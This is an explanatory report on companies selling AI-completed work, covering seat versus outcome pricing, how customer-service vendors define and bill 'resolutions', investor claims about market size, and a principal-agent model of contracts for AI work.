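# Companies that sell AI-generated work instead of software: pricing, costs, competition, liability and economic measurement

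## What it means to sell finished work instead of software

For about two decades, vendors have sold most business software by subscription. A company pays a yearly fee, and its employees use the software to do their work. Since about 2023, a growing number of vendors have offered the work itself, done largely by an AI model, at a price tied to what the model produces. According to *The Digital Payroll* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, Intercom charges for each customer-service problem its AI resolves, Salesforce charges per conversation, and Workday, which makes personnel software, charges per workflow. Investors call this business model "service as software", "AI-native services" or simply selling work. It changes what each sale costs the seller, who pays when an answer is wrong, and how the purchase appears in economic statistics.

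### One job, four ways to buy it

An online retailer that receives 10,000 emails a month from customers about late parcels and refunds can hire people to answer them and rent the software they work in. Such software is usually rented by the seat, a licence for one named user at a fixed price per month or year, regardless of how much they use it. A seat of Zendesk, a widely used system for handling support requests, cost $115 a month according to Makarov, da Costa and Pinero (2024), in *AI Is Driving A Shift Towards Outcome-Based Pricing*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). With ten agents, the retailer pays $1,150 a month for software, typically from its IT budget, and ten salaries from its customer-service budget. If the agents do the work badly, the retailer bears the loss and still pays the software company the same fee.

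The retailer can instead buy access to a language model directly from a model developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains models. Developers usually charge for each token, a small piece of text, often shorter than a word, that the model reads or writes. Training creates the model, and running it to produce output is called inference. The model drafts the replies, but the retailer's own engineers have to connect it to the mailbox and order records and check that it works properly. The money again comes mostly from the IT budget. The risk of failure stays with the retailer, which pays for tokens even when a reply is useless, and pays for more when the customer writes back.

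A third option is a fee for every email answered. The seller is now probably an application company, which builds a product for a particular job, usually on a model bought from a developer. It runs the system and absorbs the cost if a reply takes more tokens than expected. The retailer still bears the risk that the reply does not help. But it can now compare the price with what an employee or an outside call centre costs per email, so the money would naturally come from its customer-service budget.

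Under the fourth arrangement, the retailer pays only when the AI solves the customer's problem. If the AI passes the email to a person, the vendor earns nothing but still pays for the inference. The budget is the same as under the third arrangement. Makarov and colleagues noted that Decagon, a customer-service startup, offers its customers both the third and fourth arrangements.

An example with invented prices shows how the two contracts differ. Suppose the vendor charges either $1 per email answered or $1.60 per problem solved, and its AI answers 10,000 emails and solves 6,000 of the problems. The retailer pays $10,000 under the first contract and $9,600 under the second. If a faulty update then cuts the number solved to 4,000, the per-email bill stays at $10,000, so the retailer's cost per solved problem rises from $1.67 to $2.50. The per-solution bill falls to $6,400, so the vendor loses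 revenue. The retailer still bears some risk under the per-solution contract. It needs people to handle the 6,000 emails the AI couldn't resolve, and it may pay for confident wrong answers, depending on how the contract defines a solution.

### Why the seat made sense

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more user or completing one more task. For conventional software it is close to zero, because the vendor writes the program once and copies it. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivery, is therefore high. An earlier a16z essay estimated it at 60 to 80% or more.

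If an extra user costs the vendor almost nothing, cost is little help in setting a price, so the vendor needs another measure that rises with the product's value to the buyer. The number of users is a rough measure, but both sides can count it. The investor Tunguz points out that clients buy more seats as they hire, and that paying annually in advance is in effect an interest-free loan to the software company.

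The venture firm Pebblebed gives a less obvious reason. A person has two hands and limited waking hours, so they can click on only so many screens. Some users are ten times as active as others, but none is a billion times as active, so the cost of serving a seat stays within a narrow range and the vendor can safely charge everyone the same.

AI upsets this in two ways. First, an application company pays its model supplier for inference on each customer request, and the amount varies with the request. A software agent that works all night has none of the limits Pebblebed describes, so a seller charging a flat fee can lose money on its heaviest users. Model developers have had the same problem. By April 2026, Anthropic had capped the tokens available on some subscription tiers at peak hours, and OpenAI had switched its coding product Codex from charging per message to charging per token, as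 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in *Are services the new software?* (2026).

The second is that the more of the users' work an AI does, the fewer users the customer has to pay for. If the retailer's AI settles 6,000 of its 10,000 emails and the retailer keeps four agents out of ten, its spending on seats falls from $1,150 a month to $460. A software company that adds such an AI to its product without changing its prices loses seats and also has to pay for inference. Rampell (2024), in *Input Coffee, Output Code*, another a16z essay, concluded that makers of record-keeping software would have to charge for "quasi humans". For example, Workday might charge for conversations with employees, and the accounting-software company Intuit for each letter chasing an unpaid invoice.

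It is less clear how fast this will reduce the use of per-seat pricing. Emergence Capital's *Why AI-Native Services, and Why Now* (2026) says the seat licence is dying because vendors lose revenue when their customers lay off the people who use the software, though Emergence invests in the companies that would benefit. The consultancy Bain looked at how vendors charged in 2026 and found that most of those moving beyond seats were keeping the seat charge and adding a new one. About one in five software companies built around AI still relied mainly on seats. A vendor can also keep charging per seat and raise the price. Tunguz considers tripling it for an AI three times as productive as a person, though he expects buyers to resist a rise of that size in a single year.

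### Effort, output and outcome

A supplier's meter is the unit it counts to bill customers. Bain sorts the meters for AI products into three kinds. Effort-based pricing charges for resources used, such as tokens or the prepaid credits that many vendors sell in their place. Output-based pricing charges for work produced, whether or not it helps the buyer. Outcome-based pricing charges only for a result the buyer wanted. The retailer's second option is effort-based, its third is output-based and its fourth is outcome-based.

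Buyers and sellers often confuse outputs with outcomes. Bain distinguishes them by who carries the quality risk. A vendor is selling an output if it gets paid whether or not the work creates value, and an outcome if its fee depends on the business result. For example, recommended sales leads and updated customer records are outputs, while qualified leads and completed business processes are outcomes. By this test, some contracts that vendors advertise as outcome-based are output-based, because payment depends on finishing a step in a workflow rather than achieving the buyer's goal.

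With any of the three, the vendor can bill for what the customer uses or use capacity pricing, which means selling a fixed allowance in advance with no refund for what is left over. A retailer that buys 10,000 AI replies for the month and uses 7,000 is charged by output, but it pays for all 10,000, so its bill works much like a bill for seats.

Garg and Gupta's *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity* (2025), written for the venture firm Foundation Capital, describes four pricing steps: access, usage, workflow and outcome. Access means charging by the seat, and the other three correspond closely to Bain's. In one of its examples, companies that sell AI phone calls by the minute lose revenue whenever they make the calls shorter, although customers would presumably prefer shorter calls. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) extends the point to the whole industry. It argues that vendors that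 charge by the seat want more seats, vendors that charge by consumption want more consumption, and only vendors that charge by outcome are free to change how the job gets done. Sierra sells customer-service AI by outcome, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, which omits that a vendor paid per solved problem also has a reason to count generously and to prefer easy problems. Sierra does concede that outcome pricing is harder to run than the alternatives, and that it works only where the software acts largely on its own and clearly produced the result.

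### The investors' thesis

The idea of selling work took shape among venture capitalists. In a post titled *AI startups: Sell work, not software*, Sarah Tavel, a partner at Benchmark, advised founders to stop selling software that makes an employee more productive and to consider selling the work itself. The post was out by August 2023, when Torstensson (2023) commented on it in *Sell doing the job instead of selling software licenses*. Two firms published versions of the idea within a week of each other in April 2024. Emergence Capital's *The Death of Deloitte* (2024) proposed that startups use AI to compete with the big accounting and consulting firms. In *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift*, written for Foundation Capital, Chen and Gupta (2024) supplied the slogan "service as software", a reversal of "software as a service", the industry's name for subscription software. They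 argued that the buyer of a tool has to get the result out of it, whereas the seller of a service is responsible for the result. The a16z essays on seats and pricing followed in August and December of that year.

The most widely circulated version of this idea is *Services: The New Software*, published in 2026 by Julien Bek of Sequoia Capital. It distinguishes a "copilot", which sells a tool to a professional, from an "autopilot", which sells the work to the professional's client. For example, the legal-AI company Harvey sells to law firms, while Crosby sells to the company that needs a confidentiality agreement drafted. Bek advises startups to begin with jobs that companies already outsource, because the budget exists and the buyer is used to paying for a result. Switching vendors also avoids the reorganisation that replacing employees would require. Bek later told Kahn that readers had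 misunderstood "autopilot" to mean work without people. He meant that a human monitors the system and takes over the hardest parts, as a pilot does in a cockpit.

All these firms profit if the thesis attracts founders and customers. Foundation Capital's essay promotes companies in its own portfolio, Bek's ends by inviting founders to write to him, and Kahn reports that Bek wrote it partly to draw attention to startups Sequoia had recently backed. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check its numbers carefully.

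The central number is Bek's statement that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. Sequoia gives no source for the ratio and does not define "services", and articles about the essay have repeated it without doing either. The nearest published statistics give a much lower ratio. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts worldwide spending of $1,570 billion on IT services and $1,468 billion on software in 2026, or about 1.1 to one. Software spending is growing at 15.5% and IT services spending at 5.3%, so at those rates software would be the larger of the two in 2027. In *AI Race*, Gartner analysts Coshow and Lowery (2026) expect software to overtake services within three to four years.

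Gartner's category does not refute Bek because it leaves out lawyers, accountants and insurance brokers, who are much of what he has in mind. His own list is a better test. His estimates for ten service markets, from insurance brokerage to management consulting, total between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion, counting the open-ended ones at their minimum. That is slightly less than the world spends on software. The list is illustrative and mixes American with global figures, so it cannot establish the ratio either, but it does not support six to one.

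Other investors reach much larger multiples by counting wages. In a separate article, a16z put American software spending in 2022 at $313 billion and labour spending at $10.5 trillion, a ratio of about 34 to one. Foundation Capital's figure of $4.6 trillion counts both wages and outsourced services. Half of it is salaries in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources. The other half, $2.3 trillion for outsourced services, matches a Gartner forecast for IT services in 2028, which Foundation Capital quotes beside an estimate of $1.5 trillion for 2024. A year later, Foundation Capital described the full $4.6 trillion as money that companies already spend every year. On Gartner's present numbers, IT services would have to grow by about 21% a year to reach $2.3 trillion by 2028.

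The claim that businesses spend more on work than on tools therefore holds if work includes their own payroll, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on what one counts. The total is also not a forecast of any company's sales. Bek proposes offering a $100 service for $80, and that discount alone would reduce the market's value by a fifth.

A little evidence suggests that money does move from one budget to the other. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending and employs Stevens, to compare what firms paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork with what they paid model developers. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* reports that the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, and interprets this as a shift from freelancers to AI. That period begins a year before ChatGPT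 appeared, so AI may not account for the whole fall. Freelance spending is also the easiest to shift, since the work already comes in separate tasks and a client can end it without dismissing anyone.

### Older forms of payment by result

Paying for work by the piece or by the result is much older than AI. A lawyer on a contingency fee takes a share of what the client wins and nothing if the client loses, and many recruiters earn their fee only when a candidate takes the job. In customer service, Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2008) analysed the contracts of one large call-centre operator and found payment by time and by call, along with penalties and guarantees tied to service levels. In the same period, Ren and Zhou's *Call Center Outsourcing* described payment per call resolved, the retailer's fourth option, as one of two contracts in common use.

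AI changes how the seller produces the result. A call centre that wins a large client has to recruit and train people before it can take the calls, so its costs rise roughly in step with its revenue. An AI vendor can handle thousands more emails by buying more inference and adding some human checking. Investors therefore hope that AI vendors can sell to the customers of service companies while earning margins closer to those of software companies.

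Paying an AI vendor for finished work leaves an old problem in place, which is that the vendor may put too little effort into quality. In Ren and Zhou's model, a call centre decides how many agents to employ and how much effort to put into quality. Payment per resolved call could lead it to hire the right number of agents, but it still put too little effort into quality. An AI vendor has little need to decide how many agents to employ, but it makes the decision about quality every time it chooses between a cheaper model and a better one, or decides how much testing to pay for.

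## How a unit of finished work is defined, counted and billed

A contract that charges per solved problem needs a rule for deciding when a problem is solved. In customer service, vendors call the billable unit a resolution, meaning a conversation that counts as settled by the AI without a human. Each vendor writes its own rules for what counts, so the same month of conversations may contain 650 resolutions under one contract and 750 under another.

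### One conversation under Fin's rules

Fin, Intercom's AI support agent, costs $0.99 per resolution. Suppose an online retailer uses it, and a customer opens a chat about a late parcel.

The customer types "hello" and Fin returns the greeting. Fin's terms don't count a greeting as an answer, so it isn't billable. Fin then asks for the order number. If the customer left now, the chat would close after a period of inactivity and the retailer would pay nothing, because Fin's last message was a question. Instead, the customer gives the number, and Fin replies that the parcel will arrive on Thursday. That counts as an answer, so whether the retailer is charged now depends on what the customer does next.

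Fin records a confirmed resolution if the customer writes "OK thanks" and an assumed resolution if the customer writes nothing for 24 hours. The retailer pays $0.99 for either. If the customer asks for a person, Fin hands over the chat and the retailer pays nothing. Fin charges at most once per conversation, however many questions it answers.

If the parcel has not come by the end of Thursday and the customer returns to the same chat on Friday to ask for more help, Fin takes the resolution off the bill, even if the billing period has ended. The rule covers only that conversation, so the charge stands if the customer phones the retailer instead, and starting a new chat may add a second charge for the same parcel.

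Fin's base plan costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions. Unused resolutions expire, so the first 50 are capacity pricing, and a retailer with only five resolutions in a month pays $9.80 for each. Each resolution beyond 50 adds $0.99. The bill for 100 resolutions is therefore $98.50, although Fin's help page mistakenly lists it as $99.50.

Intercom has also broadened the billable unit. Under an earlier version of its terms, *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, it charged only for resolutions. It now charges for "outcomes", which include a "procedure handoff", where Fin works through steps that the retailer has set up and then passes the chat to a person, as instructed. For example, Fin might collect photographs of a damaged item before sending the case to the refunds team. The retailer pays $0.99 for the handoff and then pays an employee to finish the job. By Bain's test, the handoff is an output,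 because the fee is due whether or not the customer gets the refund.

Fin charges the retailer for a handoff if the instruction for it is in a procedure, but not if the same instruction is in the account's general escalation rules.

### Other vendors' definitions

Zendesk waits longer than Fin before counting a resolution and adds a check. Under its rules before May 2026, a chat counted after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation had confirmed that the reply was relevant. This is a low bar, since a relevant reply can still be wrong. Some simpler features had no such check, so an automatic email reply, for instance, could count as a resolution if nobody had added anything to the ticket for 72 hours.

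On 18 May 2026, Zendesk began grouping resolutions into tiers, and its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* separated "contained" from "verified" resolutions. According to Robylon (2026), a rival vendor, a contained resolution is one that the AI handled to the end without an independent check, and it is now free. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, which a second language model has confirmed within 72 hours. Díaz (2026), writing for another vendor, Aissist, in *Zendesk AI Review (2026)*, agrees about the check and warns that Zendesk redefined the automation rate on its customers' dashboards in the same release, so the rate went up while invoices stayed the same. If a Zendesk customer reports that AI handled a larger share of its conversations in June 2026 than in April, the increase may therefore come from the new definition.

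Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, scheduled charges for resolutions to start on 3 December 2026. Its *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions* sets the price at $1.00 per resolution, with no free allowance. A resolution counts only if the AI gives a complete answer and a language model acting as judge finds that the conversation was resolved. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* excludes conversations that end with a handoff, a new ticket for staff or the AI stating that it cannot help. Customers on annual plans can buy resolutions in advance at discounts of 5% to 15%, but the purchase is spread over twelve months and each month's unused share expires.

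Salesforce's Help Agent, on sale since July 2026, costs $2 per resolution. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports the formal definition of a resolution given by Prasad Raje, a senior vice-president at Salesforce. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The conversation must also either end without a handoff to a person or have explicitly positive last feedback. A customer who says nothing more counts as satisfied when the session times out, after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone.

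Under the last condition, a conversation that goes to a person can still cost $2 if the customer's final feedback was positive. However, Salesforce (2026) had promised at launch not to charge if a customer asked for a human. A buyer would want the contract to specify which rule applies.

| Product and price | Who decides | After how long | What voids the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, $0.99 | The customer, by replying or staying silent | 24 hours of silence | A request for more help or for a person; a later return to the same chat |
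| Zendesk, price varies by plan and tier | A second language model | 72 hours | A handoff to a person; a negative verdict from the model |
| Atlassian, $1.00 | A language model acting as judge | No period stated | A handoff; a new ticket; the AI says it cannot help; a negative verdict from the model |
| Salesforce Help Agent, $2.00 | Fixed rules applied to the customer's feedback or silence | 2 hours in chat, 10 minutes by phone | Negative final feedback; a handoff without positive feedback; fewer than two turns |

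The waiting period matters because many answers can't be checked right away. A customer told on Monday that a parcel will arrive on Thursday can't know within two hours, or even 24, whether that is true. Zendesk's 72-hour period would last just until Thursday.

### A worked invoice

The conversation counts in this example are invented. The retailer has 1,000 chats in a month. Every customer gets an answer and nobody leaves negative feedback. Those who ask for a person get one and leave no feedback afterwards. Another 100 customers stop replying, then come back to the same chat two days later, and an employee helps them.

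| What the customer did | Chats | Resolutions under Fin's rules | Resolutions under Salesforce's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed that the answer helped | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Went silent and never came back | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Asked for a person | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Went silent, then came back two days later | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 750 |
| Bill | | $643 | $1,500 |

Fin's bill is $643, made up of $49 for the first 50 resolutions and $594 for the other 600. Salesforce's bill is $1,500, or 750 times $2. The counts in the two columns differ only by the 100 customers who came back. Fin reverses the charges for those customers. Salesforce's definition covers what happens within the session and has no rule for a later return, so their charges remain in the example.

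Most of the $857 gap comes from price. At Fin's prices, 750 resolutions would cost $742, so the difference in definition accounts for $99 of the gap and the difference in price for $758. Salesforce has agreed to buy Fin, so it may soon set both companies' prices.

Salesforce still sells Agentforce, its wider range of AI agents, at $2 per conversation, whatever the result. The retailer would pay $2,000 on that plan, $500 more than on the resolution plan. Salesforce says Agentforce has resolved 70% of the 4.3 million inquiries it has handled on the company's own help site. A customer with that rate would save 30% by switching to the resolution plan, if its contract counts resolutions the same way.

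### Where the count goes wrong

These definitions are weakest where they count a customer's silence as a resolution, because a customer who has given up looks the same as one who is satisfied. According to Fin's help page, a customer who is frustrated with the answer and leaves counts as an assumed resolution and costs the retailer $0.99, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the chat to a person. Martin asked Salesforce whether it would also charge for a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that the company cannot see why a customer closes a tab or what they do next, and that only the conversation counts.

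If 120 of the 400 silent customers in the example had given up, neither bill would change, but the AI would have solved 530 problems instead of 650. The retailer would then pay $1.21 per solved problem with Fin and $2.83 with Salesforce.

A model that reads the transcript can catch some of these cases. If Atlassian's judge excluded 90 of the 120 customers who gave up and all 100 who came back, the retailer would pay $560 for 560 resolutions. But the judge evaluates only the transcript, so it may count a false answer as a resolution. "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday" reads like a complete answer whether or not it is true, and a customer who believes it has no reason to complain until the parcel fails to arrive.

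Zendesk and Atlassian each choose the model that decides whether their own product succeeded, and a more lenient model would bring in more revenue. Buyers largely have to trust the result. Fin and Salesforce mostly avoid this problem, since anyone with the transcript and timestamps can reapply their rules and should get nearly the same count. But those rules are cruder than a model's judgment, because they let the companies charge for a customer's silence whatever the reason for it.

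The count also rises when customers have trouble reaching a person. Suppose the retailer hides the button for human help, and 100 of the 250 customers who would have used it leave instead. Under Fin's rules, the number of resolutions rises from 650 to 750, the resolution rate from 65% to 75% and the bill from $643 to $742, although nobody has received any more help. The retailer largely controls this because it can set its own escalation rules. It also has a motive, since it probably saves more than the extra $99 when its staff no longer handle those 100 conversations. The vendor and the retailer can therefore both gain when customers, who have no say in the contract, give up.

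### The dispute over Fin's assumed resolutions

A customer posting as bosbeest (2025) on Intercom's community forum, in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. In bosbeest's judgment, Fin had not solved nine of the 16, which leaves seven out of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, which does not fit its own numbers). This is one small customer's reading of its own tickets, so it does not show how often Fin overcounts in general, but it does show that a reported rate can be more than double what the buyer would accept.

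At a product event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that it would no longer bill a conversation as a resolution if an employee replied after Fin. Bosbeest welcomed the change and asked for the same rule in the performance reports, arguing that staff would be unlikely to write to a customer whose problem Fin had already solved.

Intercom's staff then wrote that the announcement had been wrong and that a reply from one of the retailer's employees did not cancel the charge. They said the retailer pays whenever the customer gets an answer and does not ask for further help. Bosbeest replied that the promise had appeared on a huge slide beside the company's chief product officer. Intercom apologised for the mistake and said it was considering changes to how it measures resolutions. Under Fin's current terms, the charge still applies if an employee joins after Fin has answered and the customer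 has not asked for help.

A plausible reason for this rule is to prevent abuse. Another forum member suggested that without it, a customer could avoid paying by having its staff step in after Fin's answer, and Bosbeest later guessed that someone at Intercom had feared this. But under the rule, honest customers also pay when their staff correct a wrong answer. Intercom could cancel the charge only in those cases, but then someone would have to judge whether each employee's reply corrected Fin's.

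Nine resolutions cost less than $9. The larger risk for a buyer is relying on an inaccurate resolution rate, since a company that believes the AI settles 40% of its tickets may plan its staffing around that figure.

### What a buyer can do about it

Buyers can ask for records. In May 2026, Zendesk (2026) added a table that lists the tickets it has counted as automated resolutions, when it counted them, and what kind of automation handled each. Salesforce told Martin that in a dispute it can supply session counts and full transcripts. These records let a buyer check whether the vendor followed its own rules, but the buyer has to look at the cases to find out whether the customers got what they needed.

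In the invented example, the retailer could check a random 100 of the 400 silent chats against its own order records, which would show whether the parcel came or the customer phoned later. If 30 of the 100 were failures, the true share among all 400 would probably lie between 22% and 38%, or roughly 90 to 150 chats worth about $90 to $150. At two minutes per chat, the check would take an employee more than three hours. For a small buyer, that is hardly worth doing to correct the invoice, but it may be worth it to find out how many customers are leaving unhappy. A large buyer needs a sample of about the same size and has far more money at stake.

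A longer window for reopening cases would catch more wrong answers. The contract could also count a case as reopened when the customer returns by phone or in a new chat, but the vendor and the buyer would then have to match customers across channels. The vendor has to wait longer to know what it has earned, and it risks losing payment for a case because the customer came back about something else.

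Customers can use spending caps to limit their bills. Fin lets customers set a hard limit on all billable outcomes. Atlassian starts each customer with a limit of 25,000 pay-as-you-go resolutions a month, which still allows a bill of $25,000. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, notes that Atlassian sends alerts at 80% and 100% of a limit, and that paid extra usage is on unless an administrator turns it off. When a customer reaches its limit, Atlassian's AI stops resolving requests and files them as tickets for staff. Zendesk's older rules let customers pause the AI at the limit, but by default it kept running and Zendesk charged for the excess. A cap that stops the AI is most likely to take effect in a busy month, when staff have the least time to take over.

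Some Salesforce contracts don't charge by the resolution. Executives interviewed for *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* described plans that give businesses such as banks and health companies unlimited resolutions for a fee per login, or per member per month. The buyer and Salesforce don't have to agree on what counts as a resolution, but the buyer pays the same when the AI performs badly. The article advises other buyers to have the contract define a resolution and name who measures it.

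### Guarantees and revenue shares outside customer service

Support conversations are short, numerous and fairly similar, so they are easy to count. For other kinds of work, vendors have started to promise results in other ways. Cognition, whose coding agent Devin writes and repairs software, charges customers as they use it and compares the value with the cost afterwards. Under a scheme announced in June in *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026), Cognition makes up the difference in credits, up to $10 million, if Devin delivers less engineering value than a business customer pays for.

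To measure the value, a second AI agent reviews each finished Devin session. It first decides whether the session produced anything useful. Code that the customer has not merged (accepted into its own software) does not count. If the work was useful, the agent estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed. Near the end of the annual contract, Cognition converts the hours into dollars at a standard global rate and compares the total with what the customer has used.

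Whether Cognition owes credits depends partly on that hourly rate. Suppose a customer uses $1 million worth of Devin in a year and the estimator counts 11,000 useful hours (both figures are invented). At $80 an hour, the work is worth $880,000 and Cognition owes $120,000 in credits. At $100 an hour, it is worth $1.1 million and Cognition owes nothing. Wu's announcement doesn't state the rate.

The estimate of hours could also be consistently too high or too low. According to New Market Pitch's *How's Cognition doing these days?*, Cognition trained the estimator on 258 sessions from 126 users, and it achieved a correlation of 0.74, on a logarithmic scale, on sessions kept out of the training. This suggests that the estimator is fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, but it doesn't show that the hours are right on average, since doubling every estimate would leave the correlation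 unchanged. Wu argues that errors average out over many tasks, but that is true only of random errors, and the engineers whose guesses Cognition used for comparison could be biased too.

The guarantee also covers only business customers that use Devin on a large scale and meet Cognition's other requirements. Cognition compensates them with free usage, which is worth little to a customer that has decided Devin doesn't help. Wu says that the estimator measures hours of useful output and cannot replace a calculation of return on investment. A feature that took 50 hours' worth of work would count as 50 hours even if no customer ever used it.

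OpenAI has moved closer to payment by result. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported at the end of August 2026 that, in recent months, OpenAI had let some major customers pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a support interaction. A model developer that sells on these terms takes on the risk of failed tasks, which its customers carried when they paid by the token. The size of that risk depends on what counts as completing the task, so the questions about silence and judges also apply here.

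Salesforce wants to charge for business results, not just completed tasks. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* (30 August 2026) describes a wider move from subscriptions to charges based on use and on whether the software helps the customer's business. According to Dong Jing's summary of the report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, chief executive Marc Benioff told investors that large customers can now sign individual contracts for Agentforce. The fee can depend on the extra revenue from deals that the AI helped salespeople close, or on the money saved by automating customer service. Benioff's example was a charge of $2 for helping a customer earn $20 or $40, which would give Salesforce 5% to 10% of the gain. He said vendors can charge very high prices this way.

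Such a contract depends on attribution, or establishing how much of a result the vendor's work caused. Say a retailer's sales rise from $10 million to $11 million in the year after it installs the AI, and the fee is 10% of the increase. Salesforce earns $100,000 if the AI caused the whole increase, but if a good Christmas season accounts for $600,000 of it, the fee should be $40,000. The payments company Stripe, which Dong quotes, warns that sales may rise because of marketing, the season or product changes, and that customers may dispute the bill unless the contract has clear attribution rules.

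If the fee is based on savings, the retailer has to estimate what it would have spent without the AI. It knows what its support staff cost, so the obvious method is to multiply the number of problems the AI solved by the cost of having an employee solve one. For this method, the two sides again need to agree on what counts as solved.

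## When payment by result works, and how common it is

A vendor that takes a share of a retailer's extra sales earns less in a bad Christmas season, however good its AI is. Charging by the hour or the token avoids that risk, but the vendor then earns as much for careless work as for careful work. Economists analyse this choice with principal-agent models, in which a buyer (the principal) pays a seller (the agent) whose effort the buyer can't observe. In *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) use a standard model of this kind to work out how consulting firms should charge once AI does part of the work.

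The paper has some ties to the industry it covers. The Stanford laboratory where one of its authors works has received a gift from the consulting firm Accenture, and conversations with three Accenture executives helped inspire the model's two main ideas. According to the paper, the gift was not for this study and Accenture had no right to review it. The mathematics is mostly textbook material, so readers can check it themselves.

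### The contract model

The seller chooses how much effort to make, written e. For an AI vendor, effort might mean testing, tuning or running a better model. Each unit of effort is worth V to the buyer, and e units cost the seller ke²/2, so every further unit costs more than the one before. The buyer can't see e, but it does see two rough signals of it:

- an outcome signal, y = e + η + εm, such as the change in the buyer's sales
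- a cost signal, t = e + εc, such as the hours or tokens that the seller reports

The remaining terms are errors that average zero. η is the effect on the result of everything other than the seller's effort, such as the season. εm is the error in measuring the result, and εc is the gap between the inputs the seller reports and its actual effort. An error's variance, σ², measures how large the error tends to be. Because η and εm are independent, their variances add: σy² = ση² + σm², where ση² is attribution noise and σm² is measurement noise.

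The buyer offers the payment

w = α + βy·y + βc·t

where α is a fixed fee, βy is the rate per unit of measured result and βc is the rate per unit of reported input. Billing by the hour or token relies on βc, a pure outcome contract relies on βy, and a retainer consists of α alone.

One more unit of effort raises both signals by one, so it earns the seller βy + βc. The seller stops when the next unit would cost more than that, at e = (βy + βc)/k. Effort therefore depends only on the sum of the two rates, and the buyer can choose the mix that creates the least risk. The seller dislikes uncertain income and wants extra pay of (r/2)(βy²σy² + βc²σc²) to accept it, where r measures how strong the dislike is. For any given sum, this extra pay is smallest when βyσy² = βcσc², which gives

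βy/βc = σc²/σy²

The best contract pays a lower rate on the noisier signal. The two rates add up to V/(1 + rkN), where N = σy²σc²/(σy² + σc²) is the noise left after the buyer combines the signals optimally. If both signals are very noisy, the sum is close to zero and almost all the pay is a fixed fee.

Suppose σc² is 2, and attribution noise and measurement noise are 4 each. Then σy² is 8 and the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25, so the buyer pays a quarter as much per unit of measured result as per unit of reported input. If the buyer could measure results perfectly, σm² would fall to zero and σy² to 4, but the ratio would rise only to 0.5. The table shows dollar amounts when V is $100 and rk is 1.

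| Situation | σy² | βy/βc | Rate per unit of result | Rate per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of outcome noise at 4 | 8 | 0.25 | $7.69 | $30.77 |
| Perfect measurement | 4 | 0.5 | $14.29 | $28.57 |
| Perfect measurement, attribution noise cut to 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | $57.14 | $14.29 |

According to Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, AI changes these variances in two ways. When consultants use AI internally, a report may take two hours of human time plus a large computing bill that the client never sees. Hours then become a worse guide to effort, so σc² rises. When a firm installs an AI agent in the client's own systems, the agent leaves detailed logs of its work, so σm² falls.

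Both changes shift pay towards results, but only the logs give the buyer better information. If σc² rises from 2 to 8 in the first row of the table, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 1, but the sum of the two rates falls from $38.46 to $20, so the seller has less reason to make an effort. A rise in outcome pricing could therefore mean that buyers see results more clearly, or only that they see costs less clearly.

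### Why better monitoring is not enough

When an AI sends reminders to online shoppers who left goods in their basket, the retailer records every purchase to the cent, so measurement noise is close to zero. But some shoppers would have come back anyway. More detailed logs would not show which ones, because nobody can observe what a reminded shopper would have done without the reminder.

A randomised holdout avoids this problem. The retailer picks half of the shoppers at random and sends them no reminder. The season, the prices and the retailer's other advertising affect both halves alike, so they don't bias the comparison. Suppose 2,600 of the 50,000 shoppers who get a reminder buy something, and 2,400 of the 50,000 who get no reminder also buy. The reminders then caused about 200 purchases. At $10 per purchase, the vendor should earn about $2,000, whereas a contract that paid for every purchase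 after a reminder would cost the retailer $26,000.

The two halves also differ by chance, so the likely range is about 65 to 335 extra purchases, or $650 to $3,350. With ten times as many shoppers and the same buying rates, the estimate would be 2,000 purchases, with a range of about 1,570 to 2,430. The retailer also gives up roughly one sale for every sale the reminders produce, because half of its shoppers don't get a reminder. It could instead withhold reminders from only a tenth of shoppers, but the estimate would be less precise.

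Many kinds of work don't allow such a test. For example, a company can't apply a new strategy to only a random half of its business. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos expect contracts for this kind of work to always mix fixed fees, input fees and some payment by result, however good the monitoring gets.

### Whether risk is the real obstacle

The model's prediction depends on r, the seller's dislike of risk. If r is zero, the seller needs no extra pay for uncertain income, and the buyer could pay entirely by result no matter how noisy the result is.

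A consulting partner whose income for the year depends on one project may well dislike risk, but an AI vendor with a million small tasks has less reason to. If the vendor earns $1 for each problem it solves and has a 60% chance of solving each one, it can expect to earn $600,000. If the failures are independent, its revenue will nearly always be within about $1,000 of that. Failures are sometimes linked, since a faulty update can affect every conversation at once. An update that cut the success rate from 60% to 50% would cost the vendor $100,000, but the contract is meant to make the vendor pay for its own mistakes.

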